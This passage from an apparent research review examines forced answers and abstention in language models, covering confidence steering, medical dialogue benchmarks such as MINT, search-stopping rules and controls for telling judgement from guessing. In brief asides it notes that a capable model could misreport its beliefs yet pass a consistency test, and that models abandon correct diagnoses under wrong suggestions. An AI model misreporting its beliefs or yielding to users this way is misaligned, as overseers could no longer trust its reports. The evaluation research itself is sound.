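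If GPT-4o was equally accurate in both rounds on the questions it went on to answer, the published totals imply that its first-round choices on the declined questions were right about 60% of the time, well above the 25% expected from random guessing. For most of these questions, the forced answer seems to have reflected a real preference, but the model had not decided to act on it.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed the internal activity of a second model, Gemma 3 27B. They recorded its activity just before it answered 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, and averaged each group separately. They then added the difference between the two averages to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model answered 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without this change, 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence,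 and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

Between those two settings, accuracy on answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If Gemma's answers to the questions it already answered did not change, the extra answers were right about half the time. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, or 33% after ruling out the one option per question that the researchers had made unrelated to the topic. Many of the extra answers therefore drew on at least partial knowledge.

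The intervention shows convincingly that this internal pattern affects abstention. It is less certain that the pattern represents confidence in the answer. The researchers sorted questions by the gap between Gemma's confidence in its best option and its confidence in the option to abstain. A pattern built from that gap may partly encode a preference for answering over abstaining. If so, adding it would reduce abstention even if the model's confidence in its answer did not change. In their analysis, a shift in confidence accounts for about 67% of the effect, and a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice accounts for 26%. But the measure of shifted confidence also includes confidence in abstaining, so part of the 67% results from how the measure was defined.

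In the last part of the study, the researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o declined more questions at higher thresholds, and its first-round confidence still predicted which ones. An order to answer resembles a threshold of 0%. However, the models in this study gave single-digit answers without written reasoning, so the result may not hold for a model that can reason after receiving the order.

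### Judgement, bias or an effect of the cue

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Datta and colleagues also ran their method on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Accuracy was 5.2%, but the answer never changed on 39.2% of the questions. Even if all the correct answers were in that group, about seven in eight of the unchanging answers were wrong. The model may have firmly settled on a wrong answer, or it may have returned to the same default each time.

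Reasoning can also entrench an early error. When the forecasting model's immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it on only 4% of questions and settled on the same wrong answer on 72%. Agreement between the early and final answers is therefore weak evidence that either is well grounded, because the same bias can produce both.

On multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can check for position bias by reordering the options before forcing the first answer. A model that favours whichever option comes second, as one of Pathak and Krishna's robot models did, would give the same answer every turn as long as the order of the options stayed the same.

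A more general check is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles one at a time from the prompts of their 8B model and let it reason as usual. Its stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. Some of these shifts are probably noise, because each comparison uses averages of only three runs, but the forecasts evidently weren't all fixed defaults. Repeating the test with immediate forced answers would show whether those also change when articles are removed.

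The inserted text may also create an answer the model had not already reached. If the cue ends where an option letter belongs, the model produces a letter even if it has no real preference. Recording only the most probable letter makes the problem worse, because an option at 30% that beats another at 28% is recorded the same way as one at 95%.

Sarfati and colleagues avoid this by recording how the probability is spread over the eight most likely answers. The immediate answer was right 54% of the time in the third of questions where the probability was most concentrated, and 9% of the time in the third where it was most spread out. They also trained a simple classifier on such signals to decide when the model could skip its reasoning. This reduced token use by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy, so the spread helps identify questions where the early answer is good enough.

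How the evaluator inserts the instruction to answer may also matter. Wang and colleagues sent five of their models a new request containing the unfinished reasoning and the instruction "give your best answer now". For GLM-5.3 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B, they closed the reasoning and started the answer themselves. GPT-OSS lost 10.1 percentage points at the 1,500-token cut, while the other six models lost between 2.5 and 6.5. GPT-OSS's larger loss may come from the model or from the method, and telling which would require testing both methods on the same model.

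A stricter test would let the model continue from the same point several times without the cue to answer. If nine of ten continuations end in the answer that the cue produced, the model had nearly decided. If the continuations end in many different answers, the model was still undecided and the cue only made it appear to have chosen. Varying the wording of the cue would also help, because an answer that changes with the wording can't be a simple report of an earlier choice.

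### From reasoning to dialogue

None of these experiments forced answers at successive turns of a dialogue, so their results apply only partly to that setting. While a model reasons about an exam question, it receives no new facts, so any change in its provisional answer comes from its own reasoning or from noise. In a consultation, each reply from the patient can add evidence, and a good doctor model should often change its leading diagnosis. If the diagnosis stays the same from the opening complaint onwards, the later findings may have confirmed it, or the model may have ignored them.

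An inserted cue also makes it look as though the model itself had stopped reasoning and begun to answer, whereas the order in a dialogue is a message from someone else, which the model can reason about, object to or tailor its answer to. The request that Wang and colleagues sent to five of their models is closer to the dialogue order, though it arrives in the middle of the model's reasoning instead of at the end of a turn.

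The difference between recalling an answer and working it out probably does carry over. A model that recognises a textbook disease from three symptoms may have its answer ready by the second turn, so a forced answer at that point would reflect it accurately. A model that has to combine a drug dose, a kidney test result and a patient's weight can't have the answer until it has done the calculation, even if the dialogue already contains all three numbers.

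The method is easy to adapt. After each turn, the harness copies the conversation, adds the order to answer to the copy, records the answer and deletes the copy, so the order never appears in the real dialogue. *MeDxAgent* obtains a similar series of answers by keeping a running list of diagnoses in the conversation, but that list may influence the questions that follow. Copying the conversation avoids this. It also works with commercial models that hide their reasoning, because the harness only has to send an ordinary message.

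## Does it matter when the order comes and what was said before it?

A model given the same order to answer is right much more often once it has seen more of the evidence. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, using questions from *MEDIQ*, the consultation benchmark that withholds most of the patient's record. They told Qwen3-30B to pick an option without asking anything, saying it "MUST produce a factual conclusion". The model was right on 58% to 69% of questions, depending on the set, when it had only the opening information, and on 86% to 91% when it had the full record.

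The order to answer was identical both times, so the evidence accounts for the gap of 22 to 28 percentage points. The lower scores are the baseline for any interview about these cases, since a model that learned nothing from the interview would still be right about 60% of the time.

### The question first or the question last

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, varied when the question appears. Their benchmark, MINT, is separate from ROUNDS, although both have 1,035 cases. They had a language model split each multiple-choice case into short pieces, such as the patient's age, the main complaint or a blood test, and sent one piece per turn, for about nine turns on average. Joining the pieces into a single prompt lowered accuracy by less than 1 point on average, so the splitting lost little information.

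Eleven models were tested on every case under two conditions. In the ask-first condition, the question and its options came at the start, and at every turn the model could wait, answer or change an earlier answer. In the ask-last condition, the question came only after all the evidence. The table shows results for six of the models on the 600 cases from the MedQA exam questions.

| Model | Ask first: first answer correct | Ask first: final answer correct | Ask first: no answer | Ask last: correct | Ask last: no answer |
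|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 0.8% | 95.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 93.2% | 21.7% | 91.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.4% | 88.8% | 0.2% | 86.0% | 0.0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 73.1% | 76.4% | 50.3% | 75.6% | 0.3% |
| Med42-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 0.0% | 79.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.2% | 29.8% | 27.2% | 50.2% | 0.0% |

The accuracy figures must cover only the cases a model answered, since MedGemma-27B can't have been right on 76.4% of all cases while leaving half of them unanswered.

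How much accuracy GPT-5 mini loses by answering early depends on which answer the harness keeps. Its accuracy would be 76.5% if the harness stopped at the first answer and 94.8% if the harness let it revise, which is almost the same as when the harness asks for the answer last. Between its first and final answers, GPT-5 mini went from wrong to right on 20.0% of cases and from right to wrong on 1.7%.

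Fang and colleagues call such changes self-correction, but new evidence arrived between the two answers, so a model that started afresh at every turn would also improve. Weaker models didn't always benefit. Qwen2.5-3B went from right to wrong in 16.0% of cases and from wrong to right in 9.6%.

Many first answers came very early. Fang and colleagues report that over 55% of answers came within the first two turns, but they don't say which models this includes. The chart beside this percentage shows only GPT-5 mini, and the models differed widely. In cases with nine turns, Med42-70B gave its first answer at turn 1.0 on average, GPT-5 mini at 3.7 and MedGemma-27B at 7.2.

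Med42-70B answered 99.9% of cases as soon as it was given the question and options, before it received any information about the patient. Its first-answer accuracy of 38.5% is therefore a baseline for its performance without that information. Its final accuracy of 68.3% shows that it used the later findings.

### Why MedGemma's abstentions disappeared

MedGemma-27B gave no answer on 50.3% of MedQA cases when the question came first and on 0.3% when it came last. The two conditions differ in both timing and format, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of an order to answer.

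In the ask-first condition, the instructions tell the model to wait if it has too little information, and this still applies after the last piece of evidence. The instructions also don't give the number of turns, so a model that replies "wait" on the last turn may expect another test result. Its reply would then be a deferral, but Fang and colleagues count it as an abstention because the case ends without an answer.

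Under the ask-last instructions, the model should wait only while the messages contain no question, and use the action "answer" once one appears. The late question therefore also changes which replies are valid. Asking late also keeps the model from committing to an answer early, which may change how it reads the evidence. This isn't quite a forced-answer directive, because nothing explicitly forbids the model to say that it can't tell.

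Two more conditions would separate these effects. One would put the question first and add "You must now answer" after the last finding. The other would put the question last and still allow the model to decline. If MedGemma still declined half the cases in the second condition, most of the drop would be due to the format.

The published figures do give a rough idea of what the extra answers were worth. Suppose MedGemma was equally accurate in both conditions on the cases it answered in the ask-first condition. Its accuracy on the additional cases was then

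$$\frac{0.997 \times 75.6\% - 0.497 \times 76.4\%}{0.997 - 0.497} \approx 75\%.$$

MedGemma's forced answers here were about as good as its voluntary ones, and far better than most forced answers to declined questions in other experiments. Apparently, it could already have given a good answer in many of these cases before it was ordered to. In ROUNDS, it abstained far less often, even when explicitly offered the option to abstain.

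The same calculation gives about 83% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 93.2% for its voluntary answers, so the cases it left unanswered were probably somewhat harder. For Qwen2.5-3B, it gives an impossible 105%, so asking last must also have improved that model's answers on cases it was already willing to answer. An evaluator therefore can't treat the two conditions as the same test with and without an order to answer.

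Models that waited longer to answer also lost less accuracy between the full case and their first answer. Selection may explain part of this, because MedGemma-27B, the model that waited longest, left 46.7% of the nine-turn cases unanswered, and those cases don't count against it.

### Findings that prompt an answer

Fang and colleagues also moved laboratory results to different points in ten-turn cases. GPT-5 mini gave its first answer on the same turn as the results in 75.0% of cases when they came at turn 2, 13.9% when they came at turn 5, and 8.3% when they came at turn 10. The turn 2 rate was higher for diseases that doctors diagnose mainly from laboratory tests (88.0%) than for others (45.5%).

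These percentages fit a sample of only 36 cases, 25 of them involving such diseases. The figures for turns 5 and 10 are also low partly because GPT-5 mini had often answered before the results arrived. Still, the model answered on turn 2 in three-quarters of cases, much earlier than usual, so the laboratory results probably prompted it to commit.

Committing sooner didn't make GPT-5 mini's first answers noticeably worse. On the larger set of 249 cases with laboratory findings, its first answer was correct 76.8% of the time when the results came early, 77.6% when they came in the middle and 77.1% when they came late.

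According to the paper's abstract, however, placing the laboratory results late prevents an accuracy drop of up to 23.3%. That number matches a different comparison, in which the results came late in both conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 69.1% of its first answers when the question came first and on 92.4% when it came last, so the difference comes from when and how the question was asked.

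### Rejecting early answers

A harness can also refuse to accept an answer too soon, which is the opposite of forcing one. Huang and colleagues tried this with logic problems about an invented person called Alice. The model received some facts about her and a list of rules, such as that anyone plain and proud is smart, and had to work out whether she had a particular trait. In the problems used for this test, the model needed three missing facts together in the worst case, and it could ask for one per turn.

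The main measure was whether the facts a model had gathered were enough to determine the correct answer, regardless of the answer it gave. In the intervention, if the model answered before asking three questions, the harness rejected the answer and told it to ask another. After three questions, the model could answer at any point, even if it had asked for the wrong facts.

| Model | Had enough facts, free to answer | Had enough facts, early answers rejected |
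|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.5% | 53.2% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.8% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.8% | 88.7% |

Only the gains for the two Qwen models were statistically significant. The other two rarely stopped too soon in the first place.

Rejecting an answer also hints to the model that it is missing something. Qwen3-30B averaged 4.9 turns, up from 3.7. Huang and colleagues note that the increases went beyond what the three-question minimum required, and suggest that the rejection made the models more cautious. A control that rejected some answers at random, including well-supported ones, would show how much of the gain came from that hint.

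The study doesn't report how the intervention affected the accuracy of the answers themselves. Without it, Qwen3-30B was right 61.8% of the time, even though it had enough facts in only 27.5% of runs. Each problem appeared once with a true answer and once with a false one, so a coin flip would be right half the time. A model that always answered correctly when it had enough facts and guessed otherwise would score

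$$0.275 + 0.725 \times 0.5 = 0.64.$$

Qwen3-30B's actual score was close to that. It was not ordered to answer and was even instructed not to guess. Many of its voluntary answers were probably guesses, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a voluntary answer reflects judgement.

### Requiring more questions

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *InteractComp*, required models to ask a simulated user a minimum number of questions during a search task. Each of the 210 problems describes something obscure in terms that also fit a better-known alternative, and the user knows the details that tell the two apart. The model can search the web, ask the user yes/no questions or give its answer.

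GPT-5, the best of the 17 models, was right only 13.7% of the time, but 67.9% of the time when the researchers supplied the hidden details. It evidently could answer many of the questions but didn't ask for the details it needed.

Giving GPT-5 more rounds changed its behaviour little. On a sample of 50 questions, raising the limit from 5 rounds to 20 increased the average number of questions it asked the user from 1.1 to 1.9, and its accuracy from 14% to 20%. When the harness required it to ask eight questions before answering, its accuracy reached 40%. The paper gives the starting point as 20% in one place and 14% in another, so the gain was either 20 or 26 points.

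Claude Sonnet 4 gained only modestly from the same requirement. An analysis of the failed runs suggests why. GPT-5 had answered after very little interaction in 70.5% of its failures, whereas Claude had searched and asked questions but settled on the wrong candidate in 87.8% of its failures. Requiring a minimum number of questions can stop a model from answering too early, but it doesn't help the model choose better questions. GPT-4o mini, an older model, spent 74% of its rounds asking questions and was right only 7.1% of the time.

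Taking away a tool can also change how a model uses its turns. Without web search, GPT-5 could only ask the user or answer, and its accuracy rose to 25.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the details it got by asking. Searching helped little until the model knew which of the two things the question meant.

### Making a model stop searching

Models can also keep searching long after it has stopped being useful. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, studied this with HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two documents. The agent had eight actions, each a search, a lookup within a page or a final answer. In some runs, the researchers made the search tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from unrelated questions.

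After each result, the agent was asked, on a copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful or useless. When the source was failing, the agents called its results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. The other two answered more often, but most agents usually kept searching until they ran out of actions.

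Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions. It answered only one of them without being forced to. When the harness forced it to answer, it was right on 114, or 40%. Few of those can have been lucky guesses, so the order brought out knowledge that the model already had.

Smaller models succeeded less often, but forcing them to answer still worked better than letting them search further. After five useless results, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters succeeded 15% to 17% of the time when forced to answer and at most 7% of the time when they continued searching.

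Zhang and colleagues turned this into a rule. After the agent judged five results in a row useless, the harness removed every action except answering. They tested the rule under six conditions, including a tool that always worked, one that always failed and several that recovered after one to three failures. Averaged over these conditions, the rule raised success by 3.0 to 6.1 percentage points on 300 fresh HotpotQA questions.

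On FEVER, a set of claims that the agent must label true or false, the gain was 12.9 to 20.1 points. The rule could have produced this gain without bringing out more knowledge. A run that ended without an answer counted as a failure, while a random answer was right half the time because true and false claims were equally common.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent leaves 30% of FEVER claims unanswered and the rule makes it answer all of them. Random guessing would raise its success rate by 15 points. On HotpotQA, guessing on the same share of questions would add almost nothing, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that forced answers drew on knowledge. To judge the FEVER answers, an evaluator would need to compare accuracy on only the claims that the rule turned from unanswered to answered against 50%.

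The timing of the order made some difference. In a control on an earlier set of 300 HotpotQA questions, Zhang and colleagues replaced the agents' judgements of which results were useless with random ones at the same rate. The rule based on real judgements did better by 1.1 to 2.9 points. A simple program that marked a result as useless if it shared few words with the question worked about as well as the agents' judgements.

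An order can also come too soon. The researchers chose the limit of five for tools that recovered after at most three failures, and found that it could cut off a search just before a later recovery. When they instead told Qwen3-8B that it could answer from its own knowledge, it answered before seeing any real result 55% of the time on questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures.

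### Announcing a limit changes when models answer

Huang and colleagues left the turn budget out of their standard prompt because stating one can change when a model stops. Zhang and colleagues measured the size of this effect. One of their prompts included the number of actions, a running count and a warning that an unanswered question would count as wrong. Another described the five-result rule in words but left the decision to the agent. The table shows success averaged over the six conditions on the earlier set of HotpotQA questions.

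| Model | Standard prompt | Budget stated | Rule stated | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 20.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 26.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 43.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 52.6% | 57.2% |

Stating the budget did about as well as enforcing the rule, and considerably better for Qwen2.5-7B. When told the budget and given a failing tool, the three smaller models gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last action. Doubling the budget to 16 actions moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth and roughly doubled their tool calls, with no gain in success. Under the enforced rule, they answered at the same point with either budget.

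To find out what prompts an agent to stop and answer, Zhang and colleagues compared two groups of runs at the same step. In the first group, the agent had judged every result so far useless. In the second, it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. If a series of bad results prompts agents to stop, they should answer more often in the first group. Under the standard prompt, the four models in the table were instead 2 to 11 percentage points less likely to answer in that group. The earlier useful result may have given agents in the second group something to answer with, but a growing series of useless results wasn't making agents stop.

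Training a model to search doesn't necessarily teach it to stop when the search tool fails. Search-R1 learned to use a search engine through reinforcement learning on HotpotQA and another question set. With a failing tool, it still searched until its budget ran out on 45% of questions. On 27%, it answered from memory after one or two searches.

These results make the distinction between voluntary and forced answers less clear. An agent that answers on its last action, after a warning that silence counts as wrong, could still decline, but its position is close to that of a model under a forced-answer directive. An evaluator who compares voluntary answers across two harnesses should therefore check whether both announced the action limit and the penalty for not answering.

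### What earlier turns leave behind

By the time an order arrives, the conversation may already contain the model's own mistakes. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them over several turns. Models did worse than when they received everything at once, partly because they made assumptions early and kept relying on them after later messages supplied the missing details.

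MINT shows a similar pattern in some models but not others. GPT-5 mini reached almost the same final accuracy whether or not it could answer early. Med42-70B's final accuracy was 68.3% when it could answer early and 79.0% when the question came last, although it had seen the same findings by the end in both cases. MedGemma-1.5-4B's final accuracy rose from 32.4% to 57.0% with the same change. It usually gave its first answer on the first turn and changed its answer on only 8.4% of MedQA cases.

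The format may have encouraged this persistence. Under the ask-first instructions, a model that had already answered and now chose to wait had to repeat its previous answer. A wrong diagnosis from turn 1 could therefore appear in the conversation many times before the last finding arrived. An evaluator could test whether this matters by deleting the model's earlier answers from a copy of the transcript, keeping the evidence and asking again. If accuracy rises, the earlier answers were lowering it.

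Huang and colleagues studied games of Twenty Questions in which the model must guess on the final turn. When they gave the same completed dialogue to several models, the stronger ones identified the hidden object more reliably. Some of the wrong guesses therefore came from poor use of the answers rather than from a lack of information in the dialogue.

The order in which a model learns the facts also seems to matter, though the reason is less clear. In tasks based on clinical guidelines, Huang and colleagues found that models were right less often when they asked their questions in the wrong order, even if they eventually obtained every finding they needed. But a model that asks in the wrong order may also understand the guideline less well. When Fang and colleagues controlled the order, moving one important finding, the laboratory results, had little effect. GPT-5 mini's ask-last accuracy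 was 96.3% when the results came early, 95.9% when they came in the middle and 95.6% when they came late.

Models may also abandon a sound early assessment in favour of something the user proposes later. *Stop Listening to Me!* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can keep to a correct diagnosis, or a correct abstention, through a series of wrong suggestions.

To keep abstaining, a model has to resist every suggestion in the series, so even a small chance of giving in each time adds up. If a model had a 90% chance of resisting each suggestion, independently of the others, it would still be abstaining after five suggestions only about 59% of the time ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$). The same model would look fairly steady in a test with a single suggestion.

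Unlike an order to answer, such a suggestion also supplies a candidate answer. When Pagadala and colleagues placed a confident wrong answer in the conversation, Gemma gave that same answer in most of the cases where it stopped abstaining. If a harness orders a decision after several wrong suggestions, the model may likewise repeat one of them, and the transcript won't show what it would have said without them. An evaluator can find out by copying the conversation just before the first suggestion and giving the order there as well. If the model names a different disease on that copy but ends the original conversation with the one the user suggested, the suggestions changed its answer. If it names the disease the user suggested both times, it already favored that answer.

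## How can an evaluator tell a judgement from a guess?

Forced answers are easier to assess when the model has first had a fair chance to decline. In the two-stage protocol of Zong and colleagues, the model first answers each factual question or says "I don't know". It then gives a best guess for every question it declined. The evaluator marks the answers and the guesses against the same key, which sorts the questions into four groups: answered correctly, answered wrongly, declined and then guessed correctly, and declined and then guessed wrongly.

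Both stages happen in a single reply, because the prompt tells the model to add its best guess if it says "I don't know". The model can decline and still name an answer, which may make it decline more often. Asking for the guess in a later message would avoid this but also give the model a second attempt, as in the rerun by Ling and colleagues.

### Measuring how well the abstentions were placed

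Zong and colleagues summarise the four groups with three measures. The error capture rate, ECR, is the share of all wrong answers, voluntary and forced, that fall on questions the model had declined. Correct answer retention, CAR, is the share of all correct answers that the model gave voluntarily. J combines the two:

$$J = \text{ECR} + \text{CAR} - 1.$$

J is 1 if the model declines exactly the questions it would get wrong. J is 0 if the model is equally likely to decline questions it would get right and questions it would get wrong, in which case its forced answers are as accurate as its voluntary ones. A high J means that the abstentions were well placed and the forced answers are much less accurate than the voluntary ones, but it doesn't show whether the forced answers beat chance.

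The results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA show how the measures work. The researchers' own prompt, I-CALM, asks for a confidence figure and explains how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are scored. It also lists five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. With I-CALM, the model answered 56.4% of the questions voluntarily, 35.5% of those answers were wrong, and CAR was 0.808.

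For every 1,000 questions, there were 564 voluntary answers, and about 364 of them (564 × 0.645) were right. Those 364 were 80.8% of all correct answers, so there were about 450 correct answers in total, of which about 86 were forced.

| Per 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered voluntarily | 364 | 200 | 564 |
| Declined, then forced | 86 | 350 | 436 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

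GPT-5 mini was therefore right on about 20% of its forced answers, compared with 64.5% of its voluntary ones. ECR is 350/550, or 0.636, and J is 0.444. The 20%, like the other forced-accuracy figures below, is calculated from the published tables.

A plainer prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know. GPT-5 mini then answered only 290 of every 1,000 questions, and the same calculation gives about 257 correct answers among the 710 questions it declined, or 36%. The next table adds two partial versions of I-CALM, which ask for confidence and announce points but leave out the principles.

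| Prompt | Declined | Voluntary answers correct | Forced answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for right and wrong answers only | 15.2% | 51.4% | 11% |
| Points for abstaining as well | 31.1% | 58.2% | 14% |
| Full I-CALM prompt | 43.6% | 64.5% | 20% |
| Plain "I don't know" prompt | 71.0% | 78.0% | 36% |

When a prompt makes the model decline more often, accuracy rises on both voluntary and forced answers, even though combined accuracy stayed between 45% and 48% with every prompt. This happens because questions of middling difficulty move from the answered group to the declined group. They are harder than most questions in the group they leave and easier than most in the group they join, so both averages go up.

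Forced accuracy on declined questions therefore depends on how readily the model abstained under the prompt. The 36% figure mostly means that the model had declined many questions it could answer, not that the plain prompt brought out more knowledge than I-CALM did. With the plain prompt, the model gave 274 fewer voluntary answers per 1,000 than with I-CALM, and 138 fewer correct ones, so about half of the extra abstentions seem to have withheld a correct answer.

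Llama-3-8B-Instruct is an extreme case because it declined 99.8% of the questions with the plain prompt. Its forced accuracy, about 30%, was therefore essentially its accuracy on the whole test.

Forced accuracy can differ at the same abstention rate because a model declines different questions, even if its knowledge is much the same. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite declined between 29% and 30% of the questions with both prompts, but its forced answers were right about 22% of the time under I-CALM and 31% under the plain prompt. Under I-CALM, more of the questions it declined were ones it would have got wrong. Low forced accuracy can therefore be a sign that a model is good at choosing when to abstain.

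GPT-5 mini's 20% may include some lucky guesses. Some PopQA questions ask for a person's occupation or religion, and a stock answer such as "politician" will sometimes be right. The baseline should therefore be a program that always gives the most common answer to each type of question.

Voluntary answers need the same scrutiny as forced ones. On SimpleQA-Verified, a harder set of factual questions, GPT-5 mini voluntarily answered 73.6% of the questions under I-CALM, and 87.1% of those answers were wrong.

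Confidence figures help somewhat to sort the forced answers. On PopQA, GPT-5 mini's confidence in its forced guesses was mostly between 0.1 and 0.4, with a peak near 0.3, while its confidence in its correct voluntary answers clustered between 0.8 and 1. GPT-4o mini's confidence in its forced guesses clustered around 0.3 and 0.5, but only about 13% of those guesses were right. Both models reported low confidence in their forced guesses, but it still exceeded their accuracy, especially for GPT-4o mini.

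### Asking whether the model can decide

An evaluator can also ask the model directly whether it can decide. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) described a patient and asked two questions in one prompt: whether the model could decide if the patient was likely to have a condition, and "If you had to make a decision, what would it be?" The model answers both every time, so each reply contains a forced decision and a statement of whether the model would have made one freely.

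The researchers used a separate conversation to ask the same model for the probability that the patient had the condition, so that neither answer could influence the other. They tested GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks, including structural heart disease and diabetes, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions. They then classified each pair of answers as "yes", "no" or a deferral.

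If the stated probability reflects everything the model can infer about the patient, the decision shouldn't improve a prediction of who is ill that already uses that probability. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a probability of 0.3 and diagnoses the condition in 20 of them. If those 20 turn out to be ill more often than the other 80, the decisions contain information that the probabilities leave out.

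Yamin and colleagues found some extra information of this kind in all 16 combinations of model and task, though the amount was usually small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the squared error of predictions by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% to 6% for the other models, and for two of those models the true average could be zero. Some of this improvement may come from noise in the stated probabilities, which varied with a standard deviation of about 0.10 when the researchers repeated the same request. An imprecise probability leaves more for the decision to add, so averaging several reports for each patient would probably shrink the improvement.

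In nine of the 16 combinations, the decisions clearly moved towards a diagnosis as the stated probability rose. In six others, the data were compatible with this pattern but didn't establish it, and Llama 4 Scout's decisions about fever broke it.

A model needs to pass both tests, because a program that guessed at random and reported a random probability could pass the first. Its decisions would add nothing to its probabilities, since neither would contain any information. Passing both tests still doesn't prove that the reported probability produced the decision. As Yamin and colleagues point out, it shows only that the model decides like a reasonable decision-maker who held that belief, and a sufficiently capable model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

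These tests treat "I can't decide" as a deferral, so they don't separately assess the forced decisions on those patients. Using the same prompt, an evaluator could take the patients on whom the model said it couldn't decide and compare illness rates between those who got a forced "yes" and those who got a forced "no". If the rates are equal, the forced decisions were no better than guesses. If the "yes" group is ill more often, even among patients with the same stated probability, forcing an answer drew out information that the stated probability didn't include.

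### Changing one thing at a time

The simplest control is to give the model the same instruction to answer, but without the dialogue. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) uses prompts of this kind for medical research questions, with and without article summaries. Its answer options include "Uncertain", which a test of forced answers would have to remove from both versions. If accuracy is the same without the dialogue, the answers can't count as judgements based on it, even if they beat chance, as they often would on *MEDIQ* cases.

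A more demanding control changes a single decisive fact. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asks a model to make the smallest realistic change that would alter a case's answer, and then to answer the new version. The method rejects changes that are too dramatic, are circular or don't support the new answer. One case asks for the first dose of heparin, a drug against blood clots, for a man who weighs 50 kg. The correct dose is 50 × 60 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. If he weighed 100 kg, the correct dose would be 3,000 units, and a model that still chose 1,500 would not be using his weight. In a test of forced answers, the evaluator should write the changes, because a model may fail to write a good variation on a case it can solve.

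A model can use a fact even if removing that fact doesn't change its answer. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) removed one type of evidence at a time and rescored the same candidate diagnoses. In a case of myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscle weakness, the record named the disease in the family history. Removing the family history reduced the diagnosis's score margin by 9.50 in a Qwen model, but the diagnosis still ranked first. In BioMistral, a smaller reduction of 6.13 was enough to change the top diagnosis. An evaluator who recorded only the final answers would have wrongly concluded that only BioMistral used the family history.

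A changed answer can also mislead, because a model that answers at random will often change its answer by chance. *CDEG* (2026), which deals with training diagnostic agents, uses a stricter check. An evaluating model compares two diagnoses on the original evidence and again on the altered evidence, each time with the diagnoses listed in both orders, and it may reply "UNRESOLVED". A piece of evidence passes only if the model picks one diagnosis in both orders before the change and the other diagnosis in both orders after it. A model choosing between the diagnoses at random would pass one time in 16, and a model that always picks the first diagnosis listed would never pass.

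An evaluator can test how settled an answer is by rewording the instruction to answer, but also needs to repeat the original instruction to see how much the answer varies anyway. When Yamin and colleagues told models that squared error would determine their score, the probabilities from GPT-5 with high reasoning typically shifted by 0.07, which is within the variation of about 0.09 from repeating the original prompt. Llama 4 Scout's shifted by 0.22, more than twice its ordinary variation, so the wording had an effect.

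An evaluator should compare individual answers across prompt wordings. Zong and colleagues tried four wordings of a confidence prompt on GPT-4o mini and found almost the same error rate each time, about 62%. Many individual answers could still have switched between right and wrong without changing that rate.

Repeated answers that agree may reflect a judgement or just a fixed habit. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, found such a habit by asking questions with no determined answer. They gave four models a person's ranking of individual items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. When neither bundle was better item by item, the ranking didn't determine the answer. The models still nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when it held only that item and the other held 20, and they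 seldom mentioned that they were assuming a rule.

Those answers would pass most of the controls above, because they depend on the ranking and would probably stay the same under rewording and repetition. Only questions that the evidence can't settle reveal that the models supplied their own rule, so a test set should include some. Offering "not enough information" as an option is only a partial remedy. On a related task, it helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise unanswerable questions, but it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that option even when the question could be answered.

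A last control, which the rerun by Ling and colleagues did not include, is to ask the declined questions again while still allowing the model to abstain. If the model then gives as many correct answers as it does when forced to answer, the second attempt explains the improvement. If it keeps declining but scores well above chance when forced to answer, forcing brought out information that the model would not otherwise have given.

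### Questions without a correct answer

Questions of value have no answer key, so accuracy, ECR and J don't apply to them. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), for example, shows a model two statements about the state of the world, asks which it would prefer, and tells it to respond only with "A" or "B". An evaluator can swap the options, reword the question and repeat it to check whether the model's choice stays the same, and can also check whether that choice fits the model's choices in related situations.

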